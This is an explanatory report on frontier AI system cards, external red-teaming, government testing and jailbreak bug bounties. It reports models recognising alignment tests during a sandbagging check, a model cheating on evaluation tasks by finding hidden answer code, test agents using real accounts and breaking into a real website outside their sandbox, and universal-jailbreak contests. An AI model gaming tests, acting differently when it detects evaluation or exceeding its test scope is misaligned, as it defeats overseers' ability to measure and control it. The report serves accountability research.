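One of OpenAI's biology tests compares each model only with the one before it. OpenAI decided in advance that a rise of 30 points in general biochemistry would call for further investigation. GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points over GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power for each answer, gained 8.29. Under that rule, four successive gains as large as the Pro version's would add up to about 33 points without prompting an investigation. Measuring every model against the same baseline would avoid this problem.

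For AI research, High means roughly the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer. OpenAI ruled this out partly because of results on a test of 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best of the three models compared was an earlier one, and it explained the cause of the problem in only 5.8% of attempts.

The slight increase in misbehaviour could not by itself change the model's rating because there was no comparable threshold for it. OpenAI assessed the increase separately and concluded that it had no evidence of severe misalignment. OpenAI has since overhauled the framework behind these ratings, calling the original obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

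### How cards spread after GPT-4

Some language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, had short model cards before 2023. In April 2022 OpenAI used the name "system card" for a document about its image generator DALL·E 2. But the card for GPT-4, published on 14 March 2023, was the first to look much like the system cards of 2026. In it, OpenAI described the work of more than 50 outside experts and printed harmful answers from an early version beside the released version's answers. It also reported an outside test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

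Other large developers published cards within months. Google included one in its technical report on PaLM 2 in May 2023. Anthropic published a card for Claude 2 on 11 July, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later with a short card and a long paper that covered its safety tests. All three cards appeared before the White House pledge of 21 July, so the pledge cannot have been the only reason for publishing them. It may have had some influence, because the White House had been meeting the heads of several AI companies since May.

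These early documents varied in content. Google and Meta mostly followed the 2019 model card template and put their safety results elsewhere. Tests for help with weapons or for autonomous behaviour became routine only later, as companies adopted safety frameworks that called for them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was founded in 2023 but did not publish a card with comparable safety tests until August 2025.

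By then the leading developers had promised such reports several times. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list three promises that Google made: the White House pledge, the G7 code of conduct of October 2023 and the commitments made in Seoul in May 2024.

### The lapses of 2025

In 2025 four leading companies released important models or products with a late card, a thin one or none at all.

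| Model or product | Release in 2025 | Card | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February | Late |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April | Late, and thin at first |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April | Same day | Thin |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | Never published |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | Late |

Deep Research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It ran on a version of o3, a model that OpenAI had not yet released separately, so customers used new capabilities for three weeks before OpenAI published a system card describing their risks. The card appeared when OpenAI extended the product to cheaper subscriptions. This suggests that the company treated the first customers as a trial group, although they were paying members of the public.

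Google's lapse drew the most criticism. The company advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and the leader on common benchmarks, which made it hard to argue that the White House pledge did not apply. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later the report had still not appeared. Google did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. It also described the release as experimental, although anyone could use the model.

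Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. Critics complained that it contained too little about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller technical report in June, when it declared the model ready for general use. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

Meta published a card for Llama 4 on time, but Nolan and Kahn report that critics found it short and lacking in detail. Detail mattered more for Llama 4 than for most models because Meta released the weights, so anyone can run it without the company's filters, and Meta cannot withdraw it if someone later finds a dangerous capability.

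OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model. The White House pledge covered only models more powerful than any then available, so OpenAI could argue that it had kept that promise. But Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* points out that in 2023 OpenAI had itself called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. In May 2025 the company opened a web page with safety scores for several models, including GPT-4.1, but the page did not explain the decision to release GPT-4.1.

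xAI released Grok 4 without a card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not see the results until the card came out in August, six weeks after the model.

The companies gave different explanations, but they had similar reasons to hurry. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. A lapse also carried less political risk under the new US administration. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology concluded that legislators would have to require the reports if companies could not keep "even their most basic" promises.

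The practice nevertheless recovered. Four of the five releases eventually had a card, and xAI published the one for its next model, Grok 4.1, on the day of release in November 2025. Criticism probably contributed, but by then the EU's rules for general-purpose models were in force and California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. It is therefore impossible to tell how many companies would have resumed publishing cards without those rules.

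### What the cards of 2026 contain

The Future of Life Institute compared the documents nine developers had each published for a recent flagship model. Five reported tests for severe dangers, though xAI's card dates from 2025.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong protections needed; below the level for novel weapons | No formal threshold; similar to Opus 4.6 | Below threshold | Risk "very low", but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview |
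| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical | Below High | No formal rating; no evidence of severe cases |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert level | Reached alert level, below the main threshold | Below alert level | Below alert level |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate | Moderate or lower | Rated together with AI research |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Scores but no rating | Scores but no rating | Nothing reported | Scores but no rating |

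Readers cannot use the ratings to rank the models by danger, because each company defines its own levels. OpenAI's "High" rating describes what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. Meta rates the risk before and after safeguards, so the same model can be rated high before them and moderate after. Google's alert level is an early warning set below the threshold that would require action.

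The reasoning behind the ratings also differs. For Opus 4.7, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get the model's help with known weapons. They found it good at combining published research but weak at devising anything new. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed the lower of its two weapons thresholds, and applied the stronger protections anyway. To rate the model on AI research, the company relied partly on the judgement of the officer overseeing its safety policy, who had watched how staff used the model. Outsiders cannot repeat this kind of assessment, although it may reveal more than a benchmark.

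Meta's reporting changed the most. Its card for Llama 4 was thin, but its report on Muse Spark included more than 50 pages on severe risks, with tests of a version trained not to refuse requests. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported scores on public tests of biology and hacking, but not which risk level the model had reached under xAI's own framework. It did disclose that the model scored worse than its predecessor on deception and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

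A company's framework also affects what it reports. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe dangers in April 2025, saying such problems needed society-wide solutions. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no assessment of manipulation in the GPT-5.5 card. Google, which kept the subject in its framework, reported a study with human participants. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to suppress votes or deepen political divisions, although its framework did not require this.

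Uplift trials, which are expensive, have become rarer. In these trials, some participants attempt a dangerous task with a model's help and others attempt it without, which shows how much difference the model makes. None of the nine developers reported a new trial for its model in the comparison. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6, but none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not reported a randomised trial since the card for GPT-5, and Google referred to one that used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not repeating a costly trial for a small upgrade may be reasonable, but several small upgrades can add up to a large one, and readers will notice the missing trial only if they compare a card with earlier ones.

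Anthropic's later cards depend even more on such comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not surpass the company's most capable model. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose a very low alignment risk. Relying on an earlier assessment saves work and is sensible if that assessment was sound, but any mistake in it carries over to the assessments of later models.

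The four other developers in the comparison were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. The Future of Life Institute reviewed their documents for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 and found no account of tests for any of the dangers in the table. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a benchmark for finding security flaws in real software, but presented this as an achievement and did not discuss the risk. The four companies may have run tests they did not publish. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular safety testing and mentions nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as loss of control, so a lack of official guidance does not explain why the Chinese developers reported no such tests.

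Governments can now also affect when a card appears. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked for a limited preview. It published a card with that preview, so most users could read about the model's risks before they could use it. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family, including the cheapest, High in biology and cyberattacks.

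### Why length is a poor measure

Cards have become so long that press coverage often mentions the page count. The Opus 4.7 card has 232 pages, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Many of those pages cover general performance and the model's possible welfare. The Future of Life Institute's page references show that Anthropic's assessments of biology, AI research and cyberattacks take up about 34 pages. OpenAI covers the same three subjects for GPT-5.5 in about 17 pages. It sets thresholds for all three, while Anthropic sets none for cyberattacks.

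Page counts also depend on whether a company repeats material in each card or publishes it once and cites it. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has little on severe risks and refers readers to a separate report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI likewise refers readers to its GPT-5 card for details of its biological safeguards.

A system card's length is most informative when the card is very short. The institute found that everything relevant in xAI's Grok 4.1 card fit on three pages, which left little room to explain how the tests worked or why the results justified a release. In longer cards, length matters less than whether the company tested the version it released, chose its thresholds before seeing the results and explained how those results led to its decision. In one of the most important sentences of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI disclosed that British testers could not verify the final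 cyber safeguards.

### The departure of David Robinson

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and had been responsible for the reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture and argued that a new rule would not solve the problem.

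Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's main objection, that OpenAI's approach of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and gave the example of OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face's systems.

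Robinson was unusually well placed to see how the company prepared its launches, though his essay is one former employee's account. If he is right about the pace, even an accurate card may describe too little testing, because staff can report only the tests they had time to run. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

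## External red-teaming and testing before release

Outside testers face the same launch dates as a company's own staff, and they also need the company's permission to access the model. They can still find problems that the staff overlook, because they bring different methods and have no product to defend. How much they find depends on terms that the company mostly sets, such as which version they test, for how long, and what they may publish.

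### From invited experts to specialist testers

According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. A small team at the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. That team later became METR, a non-profit that has since tested models for several companies.

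In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, opened red-teaming to the public. At an event supported by the White House, more than 2,000 people took 50-minute turns trying to make chatbots from eight companies produce unwanted output. The event brought in people no company would have recruited. But 50 minutes is far too short to learn whether a model could help with a difficult laboratory procedure, and no company's release decision depended on the outcome.

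Companies then moved towards standing arrangements with outside testers. By early 2025, OpenAI had a Red Teaming Network of individual experts, research institutions and civil society groups (OpenAI, 2025). It relied on specialist organisations for the most severe risks. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that it had given outside testers both early versions of o3 and the final release candidates.

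By 2026, specialist organisations were each testing for different risks. For GPT-5.5, Apollo looked for deception, SecureBio tested knowledge of biology, and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) tested skill at cyberattacks. These few organisations also work for OpenAI's rivals. Apollo, for example, has tested models for Google and Meta. This makes it easier to compare companies, but a danger that Apollo's methods miss could go unnoticed at all three.

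### Four kinds of outside testing

In open-ended red-teaming, testers follow their own ideas about how a model might cause harm. This method is good at finding failures that nobody had thought to measure, but it cannot show how common they are. If testers find nothing, the model may still be unsafe.

OpenAI also has specialists test a model on scenarios from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this exercise from red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards.

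Structured evaluation uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so testers can compare one model with the next. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Testers learn little from a structured evaluation about dangers its tasks don't cover.

Unlike private groups, government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons. The American agreements allow experts from across the government to run tests in classified settings. But the public seldom sees the full results.

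Outsiders can also review a company's own evaluations instead of testing the model themselves. OpenAI chose this approach in 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to release. It had trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what an attacker could achieve, and few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that work. Over several weeks, reviewers examined the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others. The Frontier Model Forum lists confirming a company's claims as one purpose of outside assessment, along with applying independent methods and adding expertise.

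### An engagement from start to finish

The company first chooses the testers and the dangers they will examine, and it can weaken the exercise by picking testers who have a stake in the result. More than 70 experts from the red team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, worked on GPT-5. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025 and later used it to test how well Muse Spark resisted harmful requests. Such testers may be highly skilled, but their work is not independent evidence.

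External testers sign a contract, and OpenAI published excerpts from its own in November 2025. Testers must keep confidential any unreleased model, its outputs and anything they produce using it. They need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, so a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to release cannot say so publicly without it. The terms of the contract are also confidential. Under one excerpt, most of the confidentiality obligations end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

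The company then provides access, which can differ in depth. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels:

- Black-box access lets testers put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes together with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
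- White-box access opens the whole model, and testers can even retrain it.

Most testers get only black-box access, and their results depend on which safeguards the company leaves on. Testing the public version shows what an ordinary customer could do. If the company turns off the filters around the model, the model may still refuse requests. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI's framework calls for in the most dangerous areas, has not been trained to refuse. To judge the safeguards, testers need the exact version that customers will get, so a configuration problem prevented the British institute from checking GPT-5.5's final protections.

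Deeper access reduces false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous capability. But companies have reasons to limit it. Charnock and colleagues note that testers could leak trade secrets, carry knowledge from one developer to another or misuse a version without safeguards, and that supervising them takes staff time. They think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms.

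Tests with lowered safeguards can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in August. The British institute had given AI agents internet access during a simulated attack, and some of them used real accounts and services outside the simulation. The institute identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving models from another company. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. At Irregular, a test was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and monitoring with its testers. The incidents give companies a legitimate reason to impose stricter conditions, although these could also make tests less realistic.

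Once they have access, testers need time to design tests, repeat them and correct errors. Their choice of setup matters more as models take on longer tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a simulated cyberattack in which the British institute let models use ten times as much text. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit, so testers who stop a model too early will underestimate what it can do.

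Models may also detect that they are being tested. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead its developers to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would act when it does not detect a test.

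METR (2026) met another difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by finding hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
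| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, based partly on the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but it also relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI itself.

Finally, the testers write a report and the company reviews it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would look only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said the public should therefore not rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

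OpenAI usually includes an excerpt or summary of external testers' findings in its system card. It shows testers the text first so they can correct factual errors, but it has the final say over what the card includes. Testers can publish without approval if they repeat their tests on the released model. These repeated tests are of limited use for assessing the most dangerous capabilities, because the public version has safeguards on and customers can ask only a limited number of questions.

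### What nine developers offered in 2026

The Future of Life Institute also compared the terms of outside testing for the nine flagship models whose documents it reviewed, drawing partly on the developers' answers to a survey.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access reported | Longest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK institute | Pre-release versions with full written reasoning | Not stated | By testers, after company review |
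| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK institutes, individual red-teamers | Helpful-only, no filters | Two to three weeks | By testers, after company review; OpenAI decides what goes in the card |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off | Two to three weeks | Google's own summary; Google decides what goes in the card |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Helpful-only, no filters | Not stated | Not stated |
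| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated in the card | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | No public mention | No public mention | No public mention |

Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral may have used outside testers without announcing it, but unannounced tests cannot reassure customers or officials.

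The four companies with the most detailed entries also differ in ways the table does not show. Meta finished its outside tests before it let staff use Muse Spark widely, whereas OpenAI finished them after broad internal use of GPT-5.5 had begun. The order matters if the danger comes from what a model does inside the company, for instance when it writes code with little supervision. Google does not keep the testers' questions unless they agree to share them. OpenAI offers the same on request, when technically possible. If a company kept the questions and later trained on them, the next model's score could reflect memory instead of ability.

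The institute also looked for outside verification of the quality of each company's evaluations and its interpretation of the results, and found no mention of any for the nine models. METR did, however, assess Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read drafts with and without redactions, but had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith. It warned that its process would not withstand a developer determined to mislead it.

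METR later reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6, one on sabotage (METR, 2026) and one on the risk that the model could automate research (METR, 2026). It again received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. METR issued a second version of each review to reflect changes Anthropic was making to its reports, so the company did not treat the process as a formality. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the institute's comparison, came later and had no such review. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, but those will examine whether a company follows its own safety framework.

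### Did testing become shorter?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless" and said this was the time to be more cautious. Some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on nearly final models.

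The reply is partly convincing. Automated tests run faster than experts can type questions, and a small update may need less work than a new kind of model. The six months for GPT-4 are also a poor benchmark for outside access, because OpenAI never published how long each expert had. But automation helps little with tests that nobody has designed yet, and agents that can work for hours take longer to evaluate than chatbots.

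The following figures for individual engagements are more precise. They come from miclchen, who used an AI model to collect them from system cards and testers' reports and then checked a sample.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
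| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
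| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had about a week with the first two OpenAI models listed here and at least two weeks with each of those from April 2025 on. The British institute, however, had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the model before it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most severe risks. Only the testing of GPT-5 comes close, since METR first received a version four weeks before the release and worked on it for three. These comparisons are limited because many engagements are missing, as nobody disclosed how long they lasted. OpenAI's system card and METR's report also give different lengths for the testing of o3, and METR's general tests may need more time than SecureBio's narrower ones.

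Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a short testing window preventing an outside assessment. Apollo received a first version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic candidly reported this in the system card, but kept its launch date rather than wait for the assessment.

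The depth of external testers' access has improved more than the time they are given. OpenAI now lets some testers read a model's reasoning and use versions without refusal training. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from AI systems that developers use internally, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. The study was not tied to a particular model's launch, which probably made it easier for the companies to grant this access and independence. METR plans a similar study for late 2026.

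### Payment and confidentiality

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside testers, in money or in free use of its models, and promises that no payment depends on the results. Google also pays testers for their time and checks their independence beforehand. Paying testers is reasonable because skilled testers could earn high salaries at the developers, and a system that relied on volunteers would exclude everyone without another income. According to Tech Policy Press, philanthropic money has helped fill the funding gap but is too unpredictable to support the number of assessments needed.

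Even with a promise that payment won't depend on results, a tester who relies on a few large customers has a reason to avoid upsetting them, because they can choose someone else next time. When OpenAI described its testers for GPT-5.5, it listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependence on it. It did not list Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular. Their omission is not evidence that they softened their findings, and Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a tester can openly disappoint a developer.

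Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Testers would then no longer depend on the company whose model they were examining, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone outside it decided who received the money.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes a broader criticism from Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers of the DEF CON event: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testers reduce this problem but do not remove it as long as the company chooses them, limits their access and decides what appears in its card.

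Testers also see a need for some confidentiality. METR considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for trade secrets, and thinks developers will share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential. Some findings, such as a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous, should not be published. The objection is to how much control companies have over what is published. A contract could let a company remove secrets and dangerous details but not conclusions about risk, but the excerpts OpenAI has published contain no such limit. METR's experience suggests that OpenAI has used its power sparingly, although an informal understanding would offer little protection if a report threatened an important launch.

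### Government testing and how voluntary it is

Britain set up the first government institute for testing frontier models in 2023. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. Both companies kept these agreements after President Trump took office and his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This is fairly good evidence that they were acting voluntarily, because the new administration had little interest in safety rules in 2025 and a company could probably have withdrawn without serious consequences.

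On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also accepted updated terms. Meta was not among the five developers with agreements.

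The new agreements were made in very different circumstances from those of 2024. A day earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, news had emerged that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day, so this news alone cannot have caused the agreements. But they had reason to expect that refusing would strengthen the case for a mandatory review.

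In June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies could decline, and the order gave officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

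The government used other powers, however. After Anthropic said in April that its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly, the Commerce Department imposed an export control that forced the company to withdraw Mythos and Fable, the public version. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its most advanced model only to government-approved partners. The companies pushed back, according to a CNN account carried by the local station KQ2. Anthropic was also in court with the government, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March when it refused to loosen limits on autonomous weapons.

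A test is fully voluntary only if a company can refuse it without being punished. The agreements of 2024, and especially the decision to keep them in 2025, were more voluntary by that standard than anything a company signed after the spring of 2026. No law required the later tests, but a developer that declined one could reasonably fear an export ban or stricter rules. The number of participants in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how many would take part without that pressure.

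The administration finished a framework for the new tests in August but showed it only to the companies involved, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still secret. People who had attended White House briefings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and didn't clearly define either term. Yet testing open models before release would be especially valuable, because developers cannot recall them.

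CAISI's position also weakened. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, it had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, and officials disagreed over whether the National Security Agency should take over its testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the best in Washington but notes that neither the government nor the companies were legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

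In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November CAISI still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. By then the government had changed CAISI's name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Outsiders can therefore learn that the government tested a model, but they often can't learn what it found unless the developer publishes the result in a system card.

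The Trump administration had asked developers not to give the British institute new models before release, but dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph account cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain has some of the most experienced testers, but no British law entitles them to see unreleased American models.

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made four commitments without deadlines in a voluntary White House accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company can meet the first deadline by signing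 a contract.

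## Bug bounties for model vulnerabilities

A bug bounty pays people only if they find a flaw, whereas auditors and invited testers earn a fee whatever they find. In their original form, bounties are open to anyone, so a company may hear from people it would never have thought to hire. AI developers now commonly offer bounties for flaws in their websites and apps. They have been slower to offer them for faults in their models' behaviour, and those bounties have much narrower terms.

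### How a software bounty works

Anthropic's public bounty for ordinary security flaws, which it runs on the platform HackerOne, follows the usual steps:

1. The company says which flaws it will pay for. Anthropic covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but not, for example, phishing or attacks that overload its servers.
2. A researcher reports one flaw, with steps to reproduce it and a working demonstration.
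3. Staff check that the flaw is real, new and serious, a stage known as triage. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and pays only the first person to report a flaw.
4. Engineers fix the cause. Several flaws with the same cause earn a single reward.
5. The company pays according to the severity of the flaw. Meta, for instance, considers its impact, how easily an attacker could exploit it and the quality of the report. Any reward it pays is at least $500.
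6. The researcher may publish the flaw once the company has agreed to the timing.

Bug bounties work best when a flaw is either present or absent, others can reproduce it, and a fix removes it. Jailbreaks rarely meet these conditions.

### Why model behaviour is a poor fit

Jailbreaks range from trivial to very dangerous, and a jailbreak's severity can change even if the model does not. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Staff score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The total sets a minimum rating, which staff may raise. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the rating is 0 regardless of the other scores.

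Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious when no other tool could find it, but would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects it.

Jailbreaks are also hard to reproduce. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. In one of its bounties, OpenAI accepts attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating attacks that worked only by chance, but an attack that worked on one user in ten could still do great harm if the attacker reached thousands of people.

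A single fix usually does not eliminate a model vulnerability. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but a model has no equivalent lines to change. Its developer has to retrain it or add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a model with and without such classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and required 23.7% more computing power. That is a large improvement, but a software company would not normally close a bug report while some of the attacks still worked.

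### Why companies ask for universal jailbreaks

Companies have dealt with these difficulties by making the task more like finding a software bug. They write a fixed list of dangerous questions and offer a prize for a universal jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer all of them. Researchers then know what to aim for, and staff don't have to argue over the severity of every bad answer. The task also directs researchers toward the more dangerous jailbreaks, because an attack often takes several steps and a method that works on many questions is more likely to help with every step.

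Anthropic has published results from two such contests. In the first, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic doubted the prototype was practical to release because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

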